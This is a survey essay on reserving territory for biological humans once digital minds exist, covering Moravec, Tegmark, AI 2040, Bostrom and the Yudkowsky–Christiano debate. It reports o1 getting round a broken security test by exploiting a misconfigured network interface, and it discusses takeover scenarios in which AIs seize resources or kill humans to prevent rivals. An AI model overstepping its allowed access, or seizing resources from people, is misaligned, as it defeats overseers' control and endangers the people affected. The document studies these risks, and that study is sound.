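# Reserved territories for biological humans and their historical precedents

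## What it would mean to reserve territory for biological humans

A human reserve is a territory set aside for biological humans, closed to digital minds and their industry or open to them only under restrictions. It might cover a region of Earth, the whole planet or something far larger. No such reserve exists. The idea comes from writers on the long-term future who expect computers to one day run enormous numbers of minds and ask where biological humans would then live.

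States have made comparable arrangements many times. They have left indigenous peoples part of their former land, taken small kingdoms under their protection, granted provinces their own parliaments and fenced off habitats for animals. In each case, a weaker party kept a place that a stronger neighboring power could have taken. Some of these places lasted and others did not, and that record is the closest thing to evidence about how a human reserve would fare.

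A biological human is a person living in an organic human body. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computing hardware. It may be an artificial intelligence or an emulation, a computer model of a human brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. Writers disagree about what else the term "digital mind" should require. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, counted only computer systems capable of subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) used outward traits instead: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A system can qualify without having all five.

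The disagreement over whether digital minds have experiences matters to the fairness of a reserve but hardly at all to its security. If they do have experiences, excluding them from a territory may wrong them. But machines can occupy the territory just as well without feeling anything.

A digital civilization is a large society of digital minds with its own economy and institutions. A large number of digital minds would not be enough to form one. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude, but in the median case most of them are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. Territory becomes an issue only when digital minds produce for one another, control property and make decisions together, rather than just working for humans.

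*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) describes AI agents that can make payments and negotiate agreements. As of late 2026, they still do so within human economies and under human law. At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, while Delaware is exploring a company-like entity that an AI agent would run by itself.

### Why territory becomes a question

Concern about land begins with the fact that anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that manufacturers can keep adding hardware for as long as its output pays for it. A digital population could then grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as a human population would in several centuries.

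Caviola and Saad asked their experts how fast digital minds' welfare capacity, meaning their capacity to be better or worse off in a morally significant way, might grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median answers were one year to match a thousand humans, five years to match a billion and ten to match a trillion. However, the sample probably over-represented people who take digital minds seriously, and a minority of much slower forecasts raised the mean for a billion to 89 years, even excluding answers of "never". The median expert gave a 20% chance of digital minds arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050.

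Digital minds would probably also be cheap to keep. They need no housing, transport or medicine, and Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year. If producers keep making digital minds until a mind's wage barely covers the cost of running it, wages could fall below what a human needs to eat. People who own nothing but their labour would then be unable to pay for a place to live, even if they had a legal right to one.

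Humans, meanwhile, need breathable air, fresh water, sunlight on crops, a narrow band of temperatures and a good deal of room. Computers need energy, materials and somewhere to put their heat. The heat turns out to be the tightest constraint on sharing a planet. Nearly all the energy that a technological society uses ends up as warmth, and Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what that does to a planet like Earth. In their simple model the fractional rise in surface temperature is

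$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0} = \left(1 + \frac{4Q}{(1-A)\,S}\right)^{1/4} - 1$$

where *T*₀ is the temperature without waste heat, *Q* is the waste heat released per square metre, *S* is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere and *A* is the share of it that the planet reflects, about 0.3 for Earth.

Today *Q* is only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that humans have added. Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, some 6,000 times the present waste heat. If waste heat grew by 1% a year, it would equal absorbed sunlight in a little under 900 years, and the formula then gives an average surface temperature near 70 °C. Balbi and Lingam therefore estimate that an Earth-like planet would remain habitable for about 1,000 years or less at that rate of growth.

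A digital economy might grow much faster than 1%. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* considers economies that double every year or even every month once people can copy themselves. If energy use doubled yearly from today's level, the same arithmetic gives about 13 years. No real economy would keep doubling for that long, but the calculation shows why a digital civilization could make Earth unlivable for humans without being hostile to them.

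Solar panels on the ground add less heat per unit of energy than reactors or fuel would, because they warm the planet mainly by darkening its surface. But they also cover land and take sunlight that crops and forests would otherwise use, so the competition shifts from heat to land.

All this gives digital minds a reason to go elsewhere, and they could do so far more easily than people. Karnofsky argues that digital people could live anywhere computers can run, and that energy and raw materials are plentiful away from Earth. The planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The first experiments are already in orbit. *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan, 2026) describes Starcloud-1, a satellite the size of a small fridge that carried an advanced AI chip into orbit in November 2025. Its makers wanted constant sunlight and a way to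 avoid using fresh water for cooling, as data centres on the ground do, though getting rid of heat in a vacuum is still difficult. Google launched a test satellite on 1 October 2026 for a year of trials, according to *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

So there is some physical basis for a division in which humans keep Earth and digital minds take the rest. But the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed mostly expected production of digital minds in the first decade to cluster in a few powerful countries, chiefly the United States and China. Unless somebody capped the industry early, reserving all of Earth for humans would first require removing the digital minds already there.

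### Four things a reserve may promise

A guarantee is a promise, by treaty, statute or constitution, that a territory or its self-rule will stay intact. People who speak of "giving" humans a territory may mean any of four promises, and humans could get one without the others.

Title to land means that the law recognises the residents, singly or together, as owners. The protection it gives depends on the courts that hear disputes and the officials who obey them. Even where title is enforced, owners can usually sell. If every human held a plot outright and a digital firm offered a thousand times its value as farmland, the reserve could disappear through voluntary sales. A lasting reserve would probably need land that residents hold in common or may not sell to outsiders.

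Self-government means that residents make and apply their own laws. When a region has a legal right to govern itself while remaining part of a larger state, the arrangement is called territorial autonomy. A self-governing human reserve would immediately face the question of whether its residents may build digital minds. If they may, they could turn the territory into something other than a human reserve, but if they may not, an outsider holds a veto over perhaps the most important decision they could make.

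Protection from outsiders means that some power keeps third parties away. A protectorate keeps its own rulers but hands its defence and foreign relations to a stronger state, which leaves that state as the most likely invader. For humans on Earth, protection would have to extend beyond the territory's borders, because a neighbour could ruin the territory without entering it, for instance by blocking its sunlight.

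The promise of a continuing income is the easiest to forget. Residents could grow food on their land, but they would still need to buy medicines and machine parts. If human wages had collapsed, they would live on rent, shares in the digital economy or regular payments from it, and whoever made those payments could stop them.

Actual arrangements have mixed these promises in odd ways. An indigenous reservation is land left or assigned to an indigenous people inside a settler state, and its residents may have the use of the land while the government holds legal title. Apartheid South Africa gave its Bantustans, the homelands it assigned to Black South Africans, governments and flags but no economy that could support their people. A nature preserve protects animals that own nothing and decide nothing. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* includes a human version of the preserve, which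 *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises as a future in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

### Five questions for comparing cases

The stronger neighbour is the power that surrounds a reserved territory and could take it by force. Whether it did so has depended on many local accidents. Asking the same five questions about every case makes it easier to separate those accidents from the pattern.

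1. What did the stronger neighbour want from the territory? It might be farmland, gold, labour, a buffer against a rival or nothing much. A promise about land that nobody else wants is easy to keep, so its survival is weak evidence for the strength of promises. Wants also change after the signing, when someone strikes oil or finds a use for a desert.

2. Who could change the rules? An ordinary vote in the stronger side's legislature is enough to repeal some guarantees. Others have entrenchment, a rule that makes a guarantee harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring the consent of the protected side.

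3. Who could enforce them? A guarantor is a third party with both the will and the means to enforce a guarantee. A sympathetic state on another continent may have the will only. Where no guarantor exists, the weaker side depends on its own strength or on the neighbour's restraint, including the willingness of the neighbour's officials to obey their own courts.

4. Could residents leave, and could they join the wider society? A territory whose people can move out and become full citizens next door is a refuge. Without that exit it may work more like a prison, even if its borders never move. For humans beside a digital civilization, joining might mean becoming an emulation, which some people would welcome and others would regard as dying.

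5. How long did the arrangement last? The useful measure runs from the guarantee to the first serious breach, since a law can stay on the books for decades after it has stopped protecting anyone. Calendar years may also flatter the historical cases, because Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones.

### The main positions

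There are three competing views on whether a human reserve would work. The first is that it would be wise and require little sacrifice. *Sanctuary for Humans*, a short online essay, proposes reserving Earth or the Solar System for humans, which would give up one star system among perhaps a septillion. The second is that stronger neighbours would take the reserve anyway unless they cared about humans, because leaving it alone would still mean forgoing some resources. The third is that institutions could protect it, whether through property and contract or, in a version that Shulman and Bostrom suggest, through a large majority of digital minds motivated to uphold the arrangement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people property and contract rights, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier.

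Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which both populations do very well than to find an arrangement that stops either from later trampling the other. Most of the disagreement about reserves concerns how to find such an arrangement.

Even a reserve that lasted for ever could be wrong, and there are two main moral objections to it. The first is that it wastes resources. Land kept for humans might do much more good if it went to super-beneficiaries, beings that would gain far more well-being than humans from the same resources, if they existed. The second is that a reserve discriminates. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. That question is hardest to dismiss for emulations, whose minds might differ very little from those of the humans in the reserve.

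## Proposals to keep Earth, the Solar System or the Milky Way for humans

The most detailed plan for a human reserve is in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993). The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to keep Earth for biological humans, who would live on taxes from fully automated companies, and to send anyone who outgrew human limits into space. The best robots at the time had roughly the computing power of an insect's nervous system, but he expected robots to reason as well as people by 2040 and to do nearly all of the world's work by around 2050.

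Later writers have suggested reserves ranging from a few patches of Earth's surface to a whole galaxy. Most agree with Moravec that humans could live very well on a small share of what will be available, but they disagree about who would protect that share from others.

### Moravec's plan for Earth

Moravec began with the problem of how people would earn a living if robots did all the farming and manufacturing. Farm and factory workers spend part of their wages on services, which is how a hairdresser can afford bread. Robots would not buy services, so service workers would lose that income. Shareholders would still collect dividends, but Moravec doubted that voters would tolerate a small class of hereditary owners. He expected voters to tax the robot companies and pay themselves a pension. The United States could do this through Social Security, by gradually lowering the retirement age towards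 birth.

It is harder to see why companies far more intelligent than their customers would go on paying. Moravec's answer was partly that only humans would vote. Robot companies could own property and make contracts, as companies do now, but voters could fine, restrict or dissolve them. He had few qualms about keeping even very intelligent machines in this position, because engineers could build them to enjoy it.

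He also wanted to build the law into the companies' minds. In the robots he imagined, powerful modules would model the world and make plans, while much simpler modules rated each possible outcome as good or bad. The simpler modules would determine a company's character, so they would contain the laws, perhaps the whole of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules, with weights to settle conflicts between them. A company designed this way would have no desire to cheat, because it would rate an illegal plan as bad before acting on it. Moravec compared the idea to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He expected some creative interpretations, so people would have to adjust the rules for a while until companies followed the spirit of the law.

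An accident or a malicious human could still produce a rogue company. Moravec therefore added "police" clauses, which would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw by refusing to deal with it or by using force. Antitrust clauses would make overgrown companies split into competitors. Once independent machines were living elsewhere in the Solar System, voters could widen the police clauses into a planetary defence, in which the machines that humans taxed would also protect them.

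Some of the rules apply to people, because a human who converted into an expandable robot could become as powerful as a company without any built-in laws. Moravec thought that a complete ban would drive such conversions underground and lead to ugly confrontations, while complete freedom might leave unaccountable giants trampling the planet. He proposed a compromise in which people on Earth could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human, including police protection, the subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a comfortable home in space, where they could do whatever they liked. Voters might also let a person leave behind a copy altered to prefer staying.

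Companies would move their biggest projects off Earth to avoid high taxes on large and dangerous industrial plants, and because a small "seed" factory on an asteroid could grow to almost any size using local materials. The Moon might be off limits, especially to companies that would change how it looks.

Voters are the weak point in Moravec's proposal. He expected companies competing for customers to model human psychology so accurately that they could steer people with subtle cues, the way adults redirect toddlers. He was writing about sales, but the same skill would work just as well on a vote about corporate taxes. He also expected the built-in laws to fade among machines that had left Earth. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), by his later book *Robot* he was musing that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

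Moravec made his own historical comparison, to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, where foreign workers did much of the labour and citizens lived comfortably on oil money. He thought poorer neighbouring countries were the only threat to their stability. Iraq had invaded and annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and Kuwait's oil income had not been enough to protect it. It regained its independence only because an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out.

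### Human zones under property law

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark describes a future in which humans control parts of Earth as landowners, whereas Moravec has them control the planet as voters. Conn's summary lists Tegmark's scenario as the "Libertarian Utopia", one of twelve possible outcomes. Tegmark offers it for consideration, not as a recommendation.

In this future, Earth has machine-only zones full of factories and computers, mixed zones where humans live alongside robots, emulations and people with machine parts, and human-only zones. The human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and machines with human-level intelligence. Superintelligent AIs, which are far more capable than humans at nearly everything, hold most of the power, and private property is the only thing they all uphold. The human-only zones exist because groups of landowners agreed early on never to sell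 to non-humans.

That agreement is meant to prevent a reserve from disappearing through voluntary sales. But if a resident broke it and sold to an AI, AIs would presumably also be responsible for cancelling the sale.

In the mixed zones, land is almost the only thing humans own that the machines want, and most landowners have sold a little of it for a permanent income. The human-only zones have an economy largely separate from the machines'. This makes their residents far poorer than their neighbours but also harder to starve out, because they don't live on payments that somebody could stop.

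### Earth in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more recent plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo, report that the group gives the plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

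The essay *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes and criticises the part of the scenario that divides Earth into three kinds of territory by 2036. Industrial zones contain giant strip mines and city-sized factories with no people in them. "Arcologies" are tall complexes of housing and shops surrounded by nature, just far enough from existing cities to escape their zoning rules. The remaining 99% of the world consists of historic and nature preserves. Paris and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025 but have many more tourists. Meanwhile, the robot economy moves most of its activity into space.

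The industrial zones are also a security measure. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years, and the United States could easily crush its rival. Someone could also turn new medical technology into a weapon. Governments therefore allow AI-driven growth only in zones that all of them can monitor. People elsewhere live on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Around 2040, governments trust some AIs enough to give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make ordinary policy.

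These categories classify land by how people and machines use it, not by whether its residents are biological, so the preserves protect humans from industry more than from digital minds as such. The essay on conservation gives reasons to doubt that they would do even that. Buildings and footpaths need constant upkeep, somebody has to decide whose neighbourhood becomes a factory, and some people will refuse to move. If the market decides, the richest communities will probably be the ones that stay intact. Upkeep seems the lesser problem for a society that can pay everyone $1.6 million a year, but that society would still have to settle who decides how land is used.

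The 99% figure may also be the wrong thing to measure. One reader of the essay guessed that early superintelligence would need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably much less, but waste heat from that area would still warm the whole planet. Countries in the scenario let their economies double as often as once a year, which would soon overheat the planet if energy use on Earth kept pace. Moving industry into space would therefore do more than the zoning to keep Earth habitable.

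*AI 2040* also covers the rest of the universe in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander says the group took this material out of the main text because descriptions of galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington. According to a critical essay, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, people receive permanent claims to resources in space, which they can exchange for assets on Earth. Another online essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so if the claims were equal, each would be worth a little under half a galaxy.

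A person who cared mostly about Earth could sell a claim to distant stars and buy land at home. Such trades might make Earth a human reserve without anyone declaring it one. But trade could also leave most of the planet with a few owners, who could let in whatever they liked. The critical essay cites Russia after the Soviet collapse, when the state gave citizens shares in its companies. Most people sold cheaply, and a small group had control within a decade. The essay proposes a ban on selling, pledging or leasing claims in space, similar to the legal ban on selling organs. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, however, one reader doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of claim holders.

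### The argument from low cost

The case for larger reserves rests mostly on how small a share of the future's resources they would take. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide those resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants to maximize total well-being, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as having everything, because digital minds would make the resources to be divided so vast.

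They don't derive the 90%, but a simple model gives a similar figure. Suppose that human well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If *R* is the total as a multiple of what humanity uses today, then a share *s* gives humans this fraction of the improvement they would get from the whole:

$$\frac{\log(sR)}{\log R} = 1 + \frac{\log s}{\log R}$$

The Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹³ times as much energy as humanity now uses. If benefits grow with the logarithm of energy, 0.01% of the Sun's output would give humans 70% of the improvement they would get from all of it. With 4 billion galaxies of a hundred billion Sun-like stars each, the ratio of available energy to current use (*R*) is about 10³⁴, and the same share would give humans 88% of the possible improvement. People whose wants are easier to satisfy than the logarithm implies would get even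 closer to 100%.

The 0.01% is a share of resources with no particular location. If taken from the Sun's output, it would be about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Shulman and Bostrom see it as a sensible hedge for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and as a way for the two sides to avoid a fight. They compare it to the widely accepted practice of protecting minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

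Nick Bostrom made a territorial version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered a proposal to build a superintelligence that would work out what is morally right and do it. If it concluded that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, it might convert all the matter it could reach into computers that run pleasurable experiences. Everyone would probably die, because existing human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

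Bostrom proposed instead giving the superintelligence almost everything but setting aside "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". By his count, this would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected that those galaxies would be the same under either choice, so they could not excuse what humans kept for themselves.

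The Milky Way preserve would be less restrictive than Moravec's Earth. Bostrom hoped that humans and animals would thrive there for billions of years and could develop into "beatific posthuman spirits", so people who became posthuman would not have to leave.

The preserve would also have no outside guarantor. It would last because the superintelligence did not want to take it, and if the designers were wrong about that, nobody would be strong enough to correct the mistake. A universe with many independent powers would have a different problem. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research group Forethought, points out that if an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, nearby galaxies might not find out for millions of years. Punishment would come too late to protect anyone, so the paper considers putting superintelligent surveillance on every probe before it leaves.

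### A reserve as an aid to clear thinking

One argument in *Sanctuary for Humans* for reserving Earth or the Solar System for biological humans is that it would help people make better decisions about everything else. The essay assumes that AI safety has succeeded and that humans are choosing what to do with the universe. If digital humans matter just as much as biological ones, need fewer resources and make the universe better by being more numerous, then a digital future could be thousands or millions of times better than one in which people fill the universe with others much like themselves.

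Living humans can hardly judge fairly whether the future should belong to other kinds of minds when one answer might get them replaced. They have a strong incentive to settle on whatever values keep them alive. They may also refuse to consider the question because they suspect that the people in charge would choose a future without humans for no good reason. A guaranteed home would remove much of that fear. Its residents would give up nothing in return, but humanity would be expected to decide what to do with the rest of the universe on the merits, even if that meant leaving it to other kinds of minds.

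The promise would have to come before the decision, and people would have to believe it. Anyone who thought that others might later break it would have nearly as much to fear as before. The promise is useful while people are deliberating, but once they have decided, it has served its purpose, and others could still take the land. From then on, the reserve would need some other protection, such as a sense of honour or a power able to enforce the promise.

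### Size, cost and enforcement

The table below lists the proposals from the smallest reserve to the largest.

| Proposal | What humans keep | Cost to the other side | Who enforces it | What humans accept in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's human-only zones | Parts of Earth's land | The use of that land | Superintelligent AIs that uphold property rights | A ban on enhancement and on selling land to non-humans |
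| AI Futures Project | 99% of Earth, as preserves | Industry has to fit into small zones or move to space | Governments, and later AIs they trust | Limits on AI-driven growth |
| Moravec | All of Earth | The planet's matter and sunlight, plus taxes | Human voters, built-in laws and police clauses | Limits on enhancement, or exile with a payment |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Earth or the Solar System | At most one star system in perhaps a septillion | The humans who control the future | A fair judgement about the rest of the universe |
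| Bostrom's Milky Way preserve | One galaxy | One galaxy in 4 to 100 billion | The superintelligence's own goals | The conversion of everything else |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 0.01% of all resources | 0.01% of all resources | A large majority of digital minds that favour the arrangement | A very small share of the total |

The 0.01% proposal is by far the most generous, although it sounds like the smallest. If 4 billion galaxies are within reach, humans would keep 400,000 of them.

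The cosmic fractions all apply to a civilization that has already spread across the universe. A digital civilization would start on Earth, where a reserve covering the whole planet would take everything it had. Even after it had reached the rest of the Solar System, how much it lost to the reserve would depend on whether it was short of energy or matter. Earth receives hardly any of the Sun's light, but it contains about half of the matter in the inner planets. Reserving the entire Solar System would be stranger still, because digital minds would have to use material from inside the reserve to build the ships they left in.

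Moravec and the AI Futures Project address this early period, with taxes, laws and monitored zones that humans would set up while they still held power. The proposals for a galaxy or a walled-off Solar System start later, when a superintelligence already does what its makers intended or humans already control the universe. A civilization with billions of galaxies would give up little by leaving a reserve alone, which is a good reason to expect restraint. But humans would have to secure the reserve much earlier, when setting it aside would still mean giving up a lot.

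## The view that a reserve would be taken unless its neighbours cared about humans

Even if sparing humans took few resources, they would be safe only if somebody were willing to give those resources up. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that machines with no concern for humans would not give up even a tiny amount. He was answering people who want AI to advance faster and who often claim that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big.

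### The price of Earth's sunlight

The Sun shines equally in every direction. By the time its light has travelled as far as Earth, a distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is the planet's radius. With both lengths in metres, Earth's share of the light is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{R^2}{4d^2} = \frac{(6.37 \times 10^6)^2}{4 \times (1.496 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

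or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky imagines superintelligent machines building a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors around the Sun. The shell would give off waste heat as infrared, which plants cannot grow on, so life on Earth would need a gap in the shell to let sunlight through. Leaving the gap would reduce the energy the machines collect by 4.5 ten-billionths. The same fraction of $170 billion, which was roughly the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily send $77 to any stranger who asked, but he has no particular reason to.

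Several readers replied that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, a share of his wealth more than a million times larger than Earth's share of the sunlight. But Arnault chose those causes himself, and Yudkowsky argues that willingness to give matters far more than ability. Another reader thought the comparison unfair because humans would only be asking to keep something they already have. That would matter to anyone with a sense of fairness, but an indifferent machine would gain the same energy from taking the sunlight whether or not humans already had it.

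Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the claim that a large Solar System makes humans safe from machines that don't care about them. He also believes that developers don't know how to make machines care, but he leaves that for another argument. If they did know how, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies use only about 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more.

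### Why trade may not help

The theory of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect the strong to deal peacefully with the weak. Two parties can both gain from trade, even when one is better at producing everything, if each specializes in the goods it can make while giving up the least production of other goods.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with hamburgers and cat videos. A human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. Both gain if the human makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The human gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

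If the AI can take the human's 10,000 joules, it can use them to make 500 cat videos, whereas the trade saved it enough energy for half of one. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that each side keeps what it started with, so it can't rule this out. Yudkowsky says it would be odd if humans could turn Earth's sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could by itself. He mentions the loss of Native American land as a case in which the land was worth more to the newcomers than trade with its owners.

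His other example is horses. After cars arrived, many horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and their owners sent them to slaughter. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about people. The theory of comparative advantage explains who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* rejects the comparison of humans to horses. It argues that humans are imperfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise in what AI does relatively badly, and that they would own much of the wealth AI creates. This is a reasonable answer about wages, since horses owned no wealth, but it helps less against seizure, because shares have value only while the stronger side respects ownership. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) explains, nobody needs to trade for what they can take or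 force others to produce. Law could discourage seizure, but mainly if the strongest parties needed the law themselves.

### Whether anyone would use the whole Sun

Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight. He thinks commercial pressure makes it unlikely that they would all stop after a few gigawatts, because a company whose AI went off with one solar panel and bothered nobody would count it as a failure and build another.

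He also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. His example is a security test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface and used it to launch a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. o1 was persisting at a task it had been given, which is very different from wanting the Sun. But its behaviour suggests that developers who want machines capable of curing cancer will find it hard to avoid making them persistent.

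Even an AI satisfied with modest results might end up creating one that seeks more, since the easiest way to get those results could be to build a successor that doesn't limit its efforts. And if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, it would have a reason to keep taking energy if more energy always served even one of them a little better.

Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* (2025) focuses more on the Sun's matter than its light. The number of calculations a computer can make per second has a physical limit proportional to its total energy, most of which is in its mass. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Taylor therefore expects an advanced civilization to turn at least half of the Sun into computers and other machinery within 10,000 years, and considers that a conservative estimate.

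Taylor thinks this would happen whether or not the civilization was united. Rival powers would each need more machines to keep up with the others. A united civilization could be patient and might avoid steps that are hard to reverse, but Taylor expects it to go ahead anyway because it could always rebuild the machines as different ones. This second argument is weaker, because nobody could easily turn the machines back into the Sun. A united civilization that valued the Sun, or the people living by its light, would therefore have a good reason to leave it alone, while rivals might feel unable to do so whatever they valued.

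If the Sun could be dismantled, the amount of matter set aside for a reserve would also depend heavily on whether humans insisted on keeping the original Sun. Leaving it intact would mean giving up nearly all the matter for light-years around. But artificial light could replace sunlight. At perfect efficiency, fusing about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second would match all the sunlight that Earth receives, and a billion years' supply would be about four trillionths of the Sun's mass. Earth would still need something heavy to orbit.

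### Moravec's orphaned companies

Hans Moravec wanted tax-paying robot companies to support humans on Earth, but he did not expect the arrangement to last. He explained why to the journalist Charles Platt in *Superhumanism* (1995). At first, humans would control the companies' headquarters on Earth, which would control the factories and laboratories that had been moved into space. Then a company would go out of business and leave its research division running unsupervised in space. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

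Moravec expected the orphaned machines to keep competing, as their makers had designed them to. They would use up the nearby materials and sunlight, mostly without fighting, because fighting wastes energy and a third party could eat the remains. They would get smaller and cleverer, and their territory would spread towards Earth. Since no laws held them back, they would soon overtake the machines that humans still controlled, and eventually they would want the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, though he expected the takeover to be quick and painless. He wasn't upset about it; he saw the robots as humanity's children and thought they would be interested enough in their origins to recreate people as simulations, which would use few of their resources.

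In this version, a bankruptcy ends the reserve, and nobody has to dislike humans or decide to break a promise. Moravec had designed his "police" clauses for rogue companies, but he admitted to Platt that the system was unstable. Voters could require every company to shut down its space operations before it closed. That might work for decades, but a single failure would defeat the rule if the escaped machines could copy themselves. Competition would then favour whichever of their descendants used the most resources. A well-defended Earth might still be safe for a long time, since undefended asteroids would be easier to take.

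### Fear on both sides

Hal Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noticed that Moravec's account allows for a quiet period in which the machines in space develop and ignore Earth. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected a war in that period and expected humans on Earth to be among those who started it.

De Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, divides humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build machines of godlike intelligence, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. After the Terrans take control of Earth's governments, a few hundred Cosmists move to an asteroid and secretly build weapons as well as machines. De Garis finds it plausible that the machines would leave the planet and ignore humans, but he doubts that any responsible Terran leader would rely on this, because the machines "could turn against us at any moment". De Garis, who expected billions of deaths, adds in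 a 2008 summary of the book that the Terrans would have to strike first, while they could still win.

De Garis's argument is a problem for any plan that keeps the peace by separating humans and machines, because the distance that protects people on Earth also stops them from seeing what their neighbours are building. He gives little thought to inspections, which might reassure both sides. The AI Futures Project's monitored industrial zones are an attempt at something similar. His argument also applies only until the machines are far ahead. After that, attacking them would be suicidal, and humans would have to live with the risk.

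The machines could have their own reason to attack first. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might seriously rival the first. Killing everyone could be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that assigning several superintelligent police officers to every human would not take many resources compared with feeding that human. If so, the reserve could survive, but its residents would live under permanent surveillance and could not decide for themselves whether to build digital minds.

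### Minds that care slightly

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that complete indifference would be dangerous but doubts that AIs would be completely indifferent. In the comments on Soares's essay, he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference for keeping humans alive could be enough for an AI to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

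Christiano thinks humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. He sees no strong reason to expect AIs to be less kind than that. Developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well, which seems at least as likely as evolution was to produce some kindness.

Soares replied that caring "a tiny bit" covers a huge range of attitudes, and few of them would be good for actual humans. People who care about nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that cared about something like humans might similarly replace them with an improved version, which Soares would not count as survival. He thinks getting an AI to care slightly in the right way is almost as hard as getting it to share human values fully.

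Even Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He worried most about war between AIs, in which one side might lose by waiting a few days to avoid harming humans, though the delay would hardly matter to a civilization as a whole. He also thought that runaway industry wrecking Earth's climate was a likelier danger than a Dyson shell. If he is right, the figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is a poor guide to what an AI would give up by sparing Earth, because the AI making the decision might be in a hurry to beat a rival.

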